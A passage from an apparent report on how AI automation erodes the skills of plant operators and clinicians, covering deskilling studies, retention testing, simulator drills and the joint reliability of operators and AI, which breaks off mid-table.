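Casner's team thought that pilots might keep their navigation skills by mentally following the computer's work. About every two minutes, the team asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.56. This fits the idea that attentive supervision preserves skill, but mind-wandering during a test may itself cause errors, whatever skills the pilot has kept.

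Pilots retain their manual flying skills better than their thinking skills, which is a concern for control rooms. An operator there often moves a valve by typing a number, and nearly all the skill lies in knowing which valve to move, when and how far. Field operators, who work valves by hand, depend more on manual skill.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Pilots' experience concerns conventional automation. For AI, the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

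*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes the study by Budzyń's team of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help detect adenomas. The 19 doctors, who had 28 years' experience on average, then worked with the AI on some dates and without it on others. The team compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be much smaller or larger than six points.

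The doctors found about as many cancers and advanced adenomas as before, which suggests that any extra growths they missed were mostly less serious. These are still worth finding, because removing them prevents some later cancers.

The main objection is that the study compared two periods and was not an experiment, so something other than the AI may have changed. The later group of patients contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate. Other differences may have lowered it. If the clinics were busier in the later months, the doctors may have hurried, and Zhou points out that the study did not report how long they spent searching as they withdrew the camera. There were also too few examinations to show whether most of the doctors got slightly worse or a few got much worse.

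A figure in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* adds to the doubt. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, also below their rate of 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did many of their examinations without it, and three months is a short time for people with decades of experience to forget how to search. A change of habit seems more likely. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the picture when AI was marking suspicious spots. Doctors who get used to waiting for marks may keep searching less actively when they work without the AI. The drop would then partly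 reflect reduced effort. Patients' growths would still be missed, but reduced effort would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Budzyń's team wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next. They were answering letters from critics, among them van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

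### A Japanese study that found no loss

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies at a single Japanese centre. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in the examinations they did without AI, while the weaker ones showed no significant change.

This study lasted much longer than the Polish one, but it was also observational. All the doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, so there was no group that never used it. Doctors tend to improve with experience, and nobody can tell whether these doctors would have improved more without AI.

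Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed in the same results that doctors had found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of patients examined without AI and 0.7 per cent of those examined with it. They suggested that the AI drew doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the problem would occur only while the AI is running, and a test of unaided skill would miss it.

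Okumura's team replied in *Reply to Henry and East* that the figures rest on only 31 and 16 cancers. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, and the AI mainly helps with small growths, so the team thought unmeasured differences between the two groups of patients were a more likely explanation than the AI. This defence is reasonable, but if such differences can more than double the cancer rate, they could also hide a modest loss of skill. The team accept that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy have varied too much to support a firm conclusion.

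The two studies therefore do not settle the question. The Polish result shows that a company should not assume expertise protects its experts from losing skill. The Japanese result suggests that frequent work without AI may be enough to keep a skill alive, but operators do not get such work in plants that leave a unit to AI all year.

### Newcomers who learn with AI beside them

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the largest, participants worked through 11 fraction problems, some with a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone. In a similar trial on reading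 comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent, and people who had lost the AI also skipped more questions (8 per cent against 1 per cent).

Another of the trials found a wider gap on fractions, 57 against 74 per cent, but the method probably inflated it. The researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could pass that test with the AI's help.

Much of the gap may be a passing drop in effort, since adults do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The participants earned nothing extra for right answers and could skip problems without penalty, whereas an operator facing a hot tank has far more reason to try. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Still, people who had mostly asked the chatbot for answers solved only 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76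 per cent for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more willing to work.

A second trial was about learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if they asked. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The group with the assistant had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

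The gap was widest in debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), the skill a person needs most to supervise an AI that writes code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

Quiz scores varied with how people used the AI. Seven people who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent. Four who had the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent. Another four, who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors, averaged 24 per cent, although they spent the longest on the tasks. These groups are tiny and self-selected, so the figures are only suggestive. The exercise also lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so the study did not measure what people would have known a month later.

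Some evidence suggests, however, that training with AI can improve skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with and without AI, and found that those who had trained with it did better in their later examinations. The study covered only six doctors, but the result is plausible because an AI that marks a growth on the screen shows the trainee what a growth looks like, much as a teacher would by pointing.

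Whether AI helps or harms a learner thus seems to depend on how much of the work it leaves them. The AI at Yokkaichi leaves very little. A newcomer who joins after it has taken over the column sees the valves move but never has to choose a setting or recover from choosing a bad one. Asking good questions would help, but this AI is a valve controller trained by reinforcement learning and can't answer them.

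### Forty upsets a year

The people in these studies were pilots, doctors, programmers and volunteers recruited online. None measured plant operators before and after an AI took over part of their work, so a company has to infer the effect on its own crews. The nearest evidence is a remark by Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) that chemical operators, like astronauts and army riflemen, lose procedural skills without practice, within a few weeks for many tasks.

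The amount of practice an AI takes away is easier to calculate. Suppose a plant's five crews share 40 upsets a year equally, and the company installs an AI that handles 95 per cent of them.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Upsets a year left to the crews | 40 | 2 |
| Upsets a year for each crew | 8 | 0.4 |
| Average time between upsets for one crew | 6.5 weeks | 2.5 years |
| Time for a new operator to meet 20 upsets | 2.5 years | 50 years |

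If upsets occur at random, about one crew in seven will go five years without one. At the rate in the 2025 meta-analysis, people lose half their trained accuracy in a little over six months, which is less than a quarter of the average wait between upsets. Experienced crews may keep their skills longer. New operators have a different problem, because they would retire before meeting as many upsets as their predecessors met in their first few years.

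The two remaining upsets are also likely to be the hardest, since an AI tends to fail on unusual events. Crews used to prepare for hard upsets by handling easier ones.

The plant may still be safer with the AI. Suppose that without it the crews mishandled 1 per cent of the 38 easier upsets and 10 per cent of the two hard ones, or 0.58 upsets a year. If the AI deals with all 38 correctly, that total will rise only if the crews, now out of practice, mishandle more than 29 per cent of the hard ones, almost three times their earlier rate.

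That calculation counts every mishandled upset as equally bad. If a mishandled hard upset does ten times as much harm as an easy one, the break-even point falls from 29 to about 12 per cent, and a small loss of skill that raises the crews' failure rate from 10 to 12 per cent cancels the AI's benefit. The case for such an AI therefore depends on how much worse the rare failures are and how far lack of practice raises the crews' failure rate. Engineers can estimate the difference in harm from the plant's safety case. Research on skill retention gives reason to expect the failure rate to rise, but does not show by how much.

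### Which skills can a company let go?

People have always given up skills that machines made unnecessary, usually without harm. Van de Sande and colleagues make this point about the Polish doctors, comparing AI with calculators and autopilots, and prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths can pay more attention to exposing the hidden folds of the bowel, which may benefit patients. The researchers think this reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

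That is right in principle, but the hospital or plant still has to decide which abilities those are. One way is to consider how soon each skill would be needed. A company can accept losing a skill if people could relearn it, or fetch someone who has it, before any harm occurred. Skills that a crew would need within minutes have to be kept, unless automatic protection can do the job instead.

| Skill | If the AI fails | Can the company let it go? |
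|---|---|---|
| Setting the two valves at Yokkaichi by hand | Safety instrumentation protects the plant, but production may suffer | Perhaps, if it accepts more shutdowns |
| Working out how to arrange fuel in a reactor core | Engineers have time to call in a specialist | In most engineers, but a few must be able to check the result |
| Tracing a cooling fault from a screenful of alarms | The crew may have only minutes | No |
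| Holding steady a process that has no safe state | Operators may be the last protection | No |

The fuel example shows why time is not the only guide. Engineers who no longer plan the core still need to recognise a bad plan, and the debugging results suggest that people learn to recognise errors largely by making and correcting their own. A company that keeps no one in practice has to take the AI's output on trust. A few practised specialists are enough for slow work like this, as long as they train successors before they retire.

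Some skills also matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which an adult can leave to a calculator but a child has to master to learn algebra. Setting valves by hand may be a similar skill at Yokkaichi. The plant may be able to control the column without it, but it was also how operators learned enough about the column to judge the AI's odd moves.

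## Keeping operators able to work without AI

Once a company has decided which skills it cannot let go, it needs a way to tell whether its operators still have them. Skill retention is how well people can still do a task after a time without practice. To check it, a company has to specify four things:

- **the task**, such as locating a coolant leak;
- **the standard**, such as finding the right place within 20 minutes;
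- **the gap** since the person last practised;
- **the aids removed**, such as an AI assistant.

A claim about operators' skill can be tested if it states a time limit, the time since they last practised and whether the AI assistant is on. For example, a simulator session could easily show whether a crew can locate a leak within 20 minutes, with the assistant off, six months after its last practice. No test could disprove the claim that "our operators can diagnose leaks", because it names only the task.

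A company should test how well operators can work without AI before their refresher training, not after it. A test at the end of a training week measures what they learned that week, not what they would remember on a night shift five months later. The company also needs results from before the AI was introduced for comparison, which Casner's team lacked for their airline pilots.

A company needs 29 consecutive tests without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that its crews do better than HSE's usual assumption of one failure in ten. A plant that tests each of its five crews once a year would take almost six years to run that many, though sister plants can pool their results to reach the number sooner. Timing the crews gives earlier warning of decline than recording only passes and failures, because a crew that has slowed from 12 minutes to 19 still passes.

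### Drawing up the list

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a second sandbox, on AI that interprets images. The regulators and companies in it agreed that safety cases will have to consider how reliance on AI could affect staff's skills in the near and long term. They thought this mattered most when a person remains responsible for the final decision on what the AI recommends, or when people have to step in to prevent harm because the AI is unavailable.

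The distinction is useful because each situation needs its own kind of practice, although these findings are not a formal regulatory position. An inspector who decides whether an AI has found a real crack in a weld has to be able to read the X-ray image without the AI's marks, while an operator has to be able to run the unit after its AI controller has shut down.

A company could draw up its list of skills like this:

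1. List every task the AI does, including small ones such as choosing which alarm to show first.
2. For each task, write down what a person would have to do if the AI were off, and what they would have to do if it were running but wrong.
3. Note how soon they would have to do it, and strike out anything that automatic protection covers or that can wait for a specialist.
4. For each task left, set the standard, the longest acceptable gap and the aids to remove.

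eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, part of the online code of US federal regulations, offers a ready-made list to compare with the result. It names 27 manoeuvres and abnormal events that reactor operators have to practise, 12 of them every year and the rest every two years. Several specify manual control, so there is a precedent for removing aids. But the list predates AI assistants and does not mention them. It also puts the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction on the two-year cycle. A company that gave such a system to AI would have good reason to practise its failure more often.

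The 2023 sandbox report by ONR and the Environment Agency advised companies to analyse the hazards of each mode in which they might deploy an AI, including loss of the skill base. In practice, this means treating skill loss much like pipe corrosion, by identifying its cause and consequence and setting a safeguard and an inspection interval. For example, if an AI assistant makes all the leak diagnoses, the crew may come to need 25 minutes for a job that must be done in 20. The safeguard in this case is practice every quarter, and the inspection is a test every six months. The company has to redo the analysis if it lets the AI act on its own diagnoses, because operators would then lose even the practice they got from checking its advice.

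### A leak with the assistant switched off

Suppose a pressurised water reactor has an AI assistant that reports the size and place of coolant leaks. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the fuel to the steam generators, where it heats separate water through the walls of thin tubes. The US rules already make operators practise leaks every year, including leaks in the steam generators and working out the leak rate. The company's entry for this skill might read:

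| What to specify | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Find the leak rate, and say whether the leak is in a steam generator, elsewhere inside the containment building, or outside it |
| Standard | Rate within 10 per cent and the right place, within 20 minutes |
| Gap | Six months since the crew last practised |
| Aids removed | The AI assistant and any displays it produces; alarms, instruments and written procedures stay |

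Without the assistant, the crew has to work out where the water is going. Say that pumps are adding 400 litres a minute, the purification line is removing 340, and the water level is falling at a rate equal to another 20. The leak is then

400 − 340 + 20 = 80 litres a minute.

An operator who forgets the falling level gets 60 and fails. The crew also has to check that the temperature is steady, because water shrinks as it cools, which would lower the level without a leak. The crew locates the leak by looking for radioactivity in the steam, which points to a steam generator tube, or for rising humidity and water on the floor of the containment building. If they find neither, the leak is probably in pipework outside the building.

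Suppose the crews averaged 12 minutes on a leak test before the company installed the assistant and 19 minutes a year later, with one crew over the limit. The company should test them again a few days later with a different leak. If the average drops back to 13 minutes, the operators were rusty or had not tried very hard, and a short refresher every few months may be enough. If some newcomers still cannot set up the water balance, they probably never learned it and need teaching.

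The combination of aids the company removes also matters. Some of Casner's pilots did worse when they shared control with the automation than when they had no automation. In a plant with an AI assistant, an AI controller and a computerised procedure system, there are eight combinations of aids being on or off, and crews should practise every one that a fault could plausibly leave them with.

### Requalification on a simulator

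The repeat training of American reactor operators is the most developed in any high-hazard plant, so it makes a good model. Their requalification programme runs in cycles of at most 24 months, each followed promptly by the next. It includes lectures, control exercises, a written examination and a yearly operating test in which operators must show they can carry out the necessary actions. They can use a simulator for anything they have not done at the plant. NRC inspectors aim to observe some of the training every quarter.

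Operators also have to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to duty. The rule measures time on shift, which made sense when a shift provided practice. If an AI diagnosed every fault, an operator could now meet the requirement without diagnosing any.

A newer alternative set of US rules for commercial reactors drops the fixed number of shifts. Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each company designs its own programme for keeping operators proficient and the NRC has to approve it. A company could therefore count hours worked with the AI off, but the NRC could also approve a weak programme if it did not ask about AI.

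The best evidence for refresher training in process control comes from Frank and Kluge (2018), *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* They taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste water plant, which took 13 or more steps and had to be done within three or four minutes. A week after two hours of training, some students practised the start-up again, some took a test on it, some rehearsed it in their heads or on paper, and some had no refresher. When everyone repeated the task a week later, all three kinds of refresher had reduced mistakes, hands-on practice the most. This held for a fixed sequence of steps, for one that branched, and for two sequences run side by side.

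The refresher took only about half an hour, which is encouraging, but the two-week gap was far shorter than the gaps that matter in plants. The study doesn't show whether the effect of half an hour of practice would last six months.

Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, note that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training like those in aviation and shipping. They tried two short formats in the field. Trainee chemical technicians who practised emergencies in virtual reality made fewer errors and responded faster, and a game-like exercise at work improved teamwork. The studies had 24 and 45 participants, so they are better evidence that such training is practical than of how well it works.

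Keeping operators able to work without AI mostly takes staff time. One simulator day a quarter for 30 operators comes to 120 operator-days a year, a little over half of one person's working year. The company also needs instructors, and a simulator if it does not already have one from training its AI.

### Do simulators only rehearse foreseen faults?

Simulator training can only cover faults that somebody has thought of and the simulator can reproduce, but operators will have to take over from an AI mainly when something unforeseen happens. Frank and Kluge's results do not show whether practice helps in such cases, because they tested students on the same start-up that the students had practised.

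The objection applies less to training in methods than to training for particular faults. An operator who can balance the flows of water can use that method on a leak no instructor imagined. The symptom-based procedures that nuclear stations adopted after Three Mile Island rest on the same idea. Instructors can also combine faults. The 21 abnormal events on the US list make 210 pairs, too many for a crew to memorise the answers.

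Simulators remain weakest at preparing crews for failures of the AI itself. Even a simulator that reproduces pumps and valves accurately cannot show how the AI fails unless the AI is connected to it, and the AI may still fail in ways nobody has found yet. Simulator training improves a crew's chances of handling an unforeseen failure, but a good test score on familiar faults overstates how ready the crew is for one.

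### Drills with the AI absent or wrong

The company needs to drill crews both without the AI and with an AI that is wrong. It should score the two drills separately, because a crew knows when it has no AI but has to discover that the AI is wrong. An instructor can set up the second drill on a simulator by feeding the AI a false sensor reading or replacing its diagnosis with a plausible mistake.

The training programmes that the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC proposed in 2024 would teach people how to identify an AI failure, how to correct the AI or take control from it, and how to restore it afterwards. Companies could easily neglect training for restoration. A crew that has taken over a unit must decide whether the AI is fit to resume control, so drills should include that decision before they end. The regulators also want training that a company can adapt as the AI changes. After an update, old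 drills may prepare operators for mistakes that the AI no longer makes.

Drills can also test whether operators are willing and permitted to act, which a written exam cannot do. One drill at Yokkaichi could have settled in advance whether operators were allowed to stop the AI.

If the AI were wrong in every drill, crews would learn to ignore it and then reject its good advice at work. In a year with 12 drills, the AI might be right in eight, switched off in two and wrong in two. The evidence for drills of this kind comes from pilot training, not from control rooms.

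Crews don't need a simulator to practise working without an AI assistant that only gives advice. The supervisor can turn the assistant off for a shift and turn it back on if the crew gets into difficulty. Turning off an AI that controls equipment is a bigger step.

### Running the plant by hand

Airlines have had to decide how much hand-flying to allow with passengers aboard, because pilots otherwise get very little of it. *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory from RASG-PA, an aviation group for the Americas, cites data from three large airlines whose pilots hand-flew for an average of less than five minutes per flight.

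In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand more often when conditions permit, at least occasionally for a whole departure or arrival. The captain should decide each time, weighing the weather, the traffic, the time of day, the condition of the aircraft and the crew's experience. The FAA opposed blanket rules such as never hand-flying at night, and it opposed quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them.

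The advice included no evidence on how much practice is enough. The FAA's *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2022) was meant to find out what airlines had done about the advice, while the agency prepared guidance for when pilots will have even fewer chances to practise.

A plant could copy most of this. On a calm day when all the equipment is working, a shift supervisor at Yokkaichi could return control of the two valves to the operators, with the safety instrumentation in place as a backup. If each of five crews did this for one 12-hour shift a month, operators would control the valves for 60 of the roughly 730 hours in a month. The plant would lose about 8 per cent of the steam that the AI saves.

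If supervisors alone decide when operators practise, production targets will usually give them a reason to postpone it. A company can respect the FAA's doubts about quotas and still record each operator's hours of manual control. If an operator has had none for six months, a manager should find out why.

Manual running also carries risks. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommended that airlines formally assess the risks of practising on ordinary flights. A plant can roughly estimate the added risk. Suppose the valves cause an upset once in 1,000 hours under manual control and once in 5,000 under the AI. The 720 hours of practice a year would then add about 0.6 upsets. If crews mishandle 1 per cent of these, practice would add about 0.006 mishandled upsets a year.

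The benefit comes in the two hard upsets a year that the AI leaves to the crews. If practice lowers their failure rate on these from 20 to 15 per cent, it prevents 0.1 mishandled upsets a year, about 17 times as many as it causes. A fall of 0.3 percentage points would break even. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much such practice helps, but they suggest that the risk is worth taking where conventional protection backs up the operator and the supervisor picks the moment well. Where one slip could cause a disaster and nothing would contain it, crews should practise on a simulator.

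### Handing tasks back for a few minutes

Much shorter spells of manual control may help operators stay alert. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used much the same flight simulation as the 1993 experiment on complacency, in which people had to catch the automation's failures while busy with other tasks. Participants completed three half-hour sessions. After 40 minutes, one group took over monitoring the engines from the automation for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took over. A third group left the task automated throughout.

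All the groups were poor at catching failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that did ten minutes of manual work then caught significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was running again.

The manual spell helped people notice failures, but the experiment did not test whether they kept their skill at the task itself. It also ended about 40 minutes after the manual spell, so the benefit may fade within a shift. Still, the method takes little time. A control room could hand one unit back to its operator for ten minutes every few hours, provided the crew is not busy and everybody knows who has control. At each handover, a valve could be left with neither the operator nor the AI controlling it. Giving manual spells only to operators who monitor poorly would be more efficient, but the company would need a supply of known failures to identify them.

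### Newcomers and staffing

New operators need more than refresher training, which only maintains or restores skills already learned. The FAA wants airlines to treat manual flight as the foundation for a pilot's other technical skills, and a plant could build an apprenticeship on the same principle. A new operator would first learn to run the unit on a simulator with the AI off. Next, they would diagnose each fault themselves before seeing the AI's answer. They would supervise the AI on shift only after passing a test without aids.

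This could replace much of the experience that operators lose to AI. In the earlier example, ten simulator days with two upsets each would give a newcomer as many upsets as 50 years on shift, though with less at stake and less surprise. Operators who remember manual control should help design these exercises before they retire. Shen and Tamkin's short trial with programmers gives some support to this order of teaching.

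The 2024 paper also suggests that companies consider keeping a minimum level of qualification for AI-assisted jobs, and enough people to back each other up. A company has to decide how many people on each crew must be able to do a listed task without AI. If each person is away one shift in five for holidays, illness or training, and their absences are unrelated, a crew with one qualified person has no cover on 20 per cent of shifts. With two qualified people, this falls to 4 per cent, and with three, to less than 1 per cent.

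Having spare operators also makes it easier for examiners to fail someone. Under the newer US rules, an operator who fails the requalification examination comes off duty until they have retrained and passed, so the examiner will be under pressure to pass them if their absence would leave the shift short. Keeping spare operators is probably the most expensive of the measures, because a company that installed AI to manage with fewer skilled operators would have to keep some of those it hoped to do without.

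### AI as an instructor

Nuclear companies may soon train operators with AI as well. Halldale reported in October 2026 that GSE Solutions, which makes nuclear plant simulators, will build Nuclearn's AI into them. Instructors will describe a scenario in ordinary language and the software will set it up. The AI will also summarise how trainees performed, adapt quizzes to their results and explain the physics of their plant during a session. Nuclearn will use simulator data to develop its own products, including decision support for operators. The companies have not published any results.

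Faster scenario writing could help, since an instructor who can set up a new combination of faults in minutes has less reason to repeat last year's. The explanations are riskier, because a trainee who does not yet understand the plant cannot tell a wrong explanation from a right one, and one who can always ask for the answer may not work it out. Automatic summaries could also leave instructors out of practice at judging a crew.

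Another problem arises if the same AI teaches operators and later advises them. If it misrepresents how a cooling system behaves, operators may learn the mistake and then find the AI's bad advice convincing. An out-of-date simulator could lead the AI and the operators to the same error, which is one reason the newer US rules require companies to test their simulators throughout their life and promptly correct or justify any discrepancies. Instructors can catch some of the AI's errors during the lesson. If it teaches that opening a valve will lower the pressure, they can have the trainee predict by how much, then open the valve on the simulator and check the result.

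## How people, AI and plant behave as one system

An AI that trains operators and later advises them can teach them a mistake and then repeat it during an upset. The AI and the operators might each do well in separate tests and still fail together on that fault. Analysts assessing plant safety therefore have to study the joint system of people, AI and plant. Separate figures for the AI's accuracy and the operators' competence do not show how often their errors coincide, or how each changes what the other does.

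### When the AI and the operator miss the same fault

Suppose an AI misses 2 per cent of faults, and an operator working alone misses 5 per cent. If the two checks are independent, both miss

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent of faults. But the two rates are compatible with any figure from zero to 2 per cent. It would be zero if the operator caught everything the AI missed, and 2 per cent if the operator caught none of it.

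The answer depends on how much more likely one check is to fail when another has already failed, which is called dependence. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes a way to estimate dependence as part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out THERP's five dependence formulas. In the table, N is the chance that the operator working alone misses a fault, here 0.05.

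| Dependence | Formula for the chance that the operator misses a fault the AI has missed | Result | Share of all faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5% | 0.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 19% | 0.4% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 53% | 1% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2% |

With high dependence, the pair misses ten times as many faults as it would if their errors were independent, and with complete dependence, the operator catches none of the faults the AI misses.

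THERP's formulas are for pairs of human tasks, so they only illustrate what might happen between a person and an AI. Yang and Park say that even for human tasks, the values behind the formulas never had a documented technical basis. They also say that engineers have used these values unchanged for over four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them.

Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from the errors of student operators starting up a reactor on a simplified simulator. For one pair of steps, two of 15 students failed the earlier step, and one of those two also failed the later one. This gives a dependence of about 50 per cent, which is classed as high in THERP. If that student had got the later step right, the estimate would have been zero. The eight pairs they list give estimates from 20 to 100 per cent, but in each pair at least one student failed both steps, so the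 list may leave out pairs with less dependence.

The AI and the operator may miss the same faults because of complacency, since an operator who is reassured when the AI raises no alarm searches less, or because a faulty sensor misleads both. Their misses can also be dependent when the sensors work and the operator checks conscientiously, because the same faults are hard for both to detect. Suppose one fault in ten is subtle, and the AI and the operator each catch all the others. If the AI misses 20 per cent of the subtle faults and the operator misses half, they miss 2 per cent and 5 per cent of all faults respectively. If their misses are independent among the subtle faults, both miss 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 per cent of all faults, compared with 0.1 per cent if their misses were independent across all faults.

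Reducing dependence can help more than improving the AI. With high dependence, halving the number of faults the AI misses would cut the share missed by both the AI and the operator from 1 to about 0.5 per cent. Keeping the old AI and reducing dependence to moderate would cut it to 0.4 per cent. Having operators check the AI on separate instruments may reduce dependence. In Yang and Park's preliminary analysis, dependence was weaker when the two steps used different areas of the display.

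A company could use a simulator to measure dependence by giving crews faults that the AI is known to miss. If crews miss 5 per cent of faults in general but 25 per cent of these, the degree of dependence is (0.25 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or 21 per cent. The company should also give the same faults to crews without the AI. If those crews miss 25 per cent too, the faults are simply hard to detect, and training people to resist the AI's influence would not help.

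### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

The calculation assumed that a fault is caught if either the AI or the operator detects it. In practice, the operator usually makes the final decision and can dismiss a correct alarm. With moderate dependence, if the operator dismisses more than about 1.7 per cent of the AI's correct alarms, the pair misses more faults than the AI would alone. The operator may still be useful, because they also stop the AI from acting on false alarms.

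Experiments suggest that people often lose some of the benefit of an AI in this way. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that each tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

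When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

One study in the review shows both patterns. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 95 per cent on the birds and 88 per cent on the reviews. The people identifying birds came close to that limit. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when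 to trust an AI on it.

That gives operating companies another reason to keep operators skilled. If operators lose skill while the AI improves, they may become worse both at doing the job themselves and at deciding when to overrule the AI.

The same team has since reviewed studies of generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, but the pattern matches their earlier review, which covered almost entirely different studies.

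In the newer data, human–AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. In most experiments in the earlier review, the person and the AI each made a complete decision, and the person made the final choice. Only three experiments fixed a division of labour in advance. The newer finding is exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Unless the company gives people a coherent part of the job, dividing the work also brings back Bainbridge's problem of leftover tasks, where people do whatever the AI cannot.

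These results do not show that a plant would be safer without its operators. Most of the experiments measured average performance over many ordinary cases, whereas a plant needs people mainly for rare ones. An operator who slightly lowers the average could still be valuable if they catch the AI's worst failures. In an experiment, researchers can also measure whether the person or the AI is better at a given task. But in a plant, the AI may be better on ordinary days and worse when something unusual happens, and nobody can be sure in advance when that will be.

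Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, describes reversing the roles so that the operator decides and the AI raises an alert if it disagrees. The operator still makes the final decision and keeps practising the task. But Adelard warns that operators may come to rely on the AI to catch their mistakes, and that this could lead the company to hand the AI the whole task, after which operators could lose their skills.

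### Four accounts of the joint system

Researchers were studying plants as whole systems long before generative AI. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out their ideas in the early 1980s and later in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005). They treat people and machines as a single system that has to keep a process under control, and they are more interested in whether the parts together can anticipate trouble and adjust to it than in counting each part's errors.

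The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more pessimistic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by Three Mile Island. He argued that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, including nuclear stations, will eventually have serious accidents whatever their owners do. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and people cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads quickly, with little slack to stop it. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

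Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees accidents as failures of control. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes operators, software and managers as controllers that must keep the plant within safe limits. Each acts on a model of the plant's state and uses feedback to update it. An accident can happen because a controller's model is wrong or because two controllers' actions conflict, even if every component meets its specification.

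Adelard uses the term "AI-modulated system" for a still wider system that includes the people and equipment at the plant, the training data, the designers, outside suppliers, and the company's process for accepting the AI into service. Adelard rejected the more common term "AI-enabled" because it implies that the AI is beneficial.

Take again the tank whose cooling pipe slowly blocks while an AI opens the valve wider to compensate. Each account would lead an analyst to look for different evidence:

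| Account | What an analyst looks for | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Hollnagel and Woods | Whether people and machines together can keep control as conditions change | Can the operator tell that the AI is running out of room to open the valve? |
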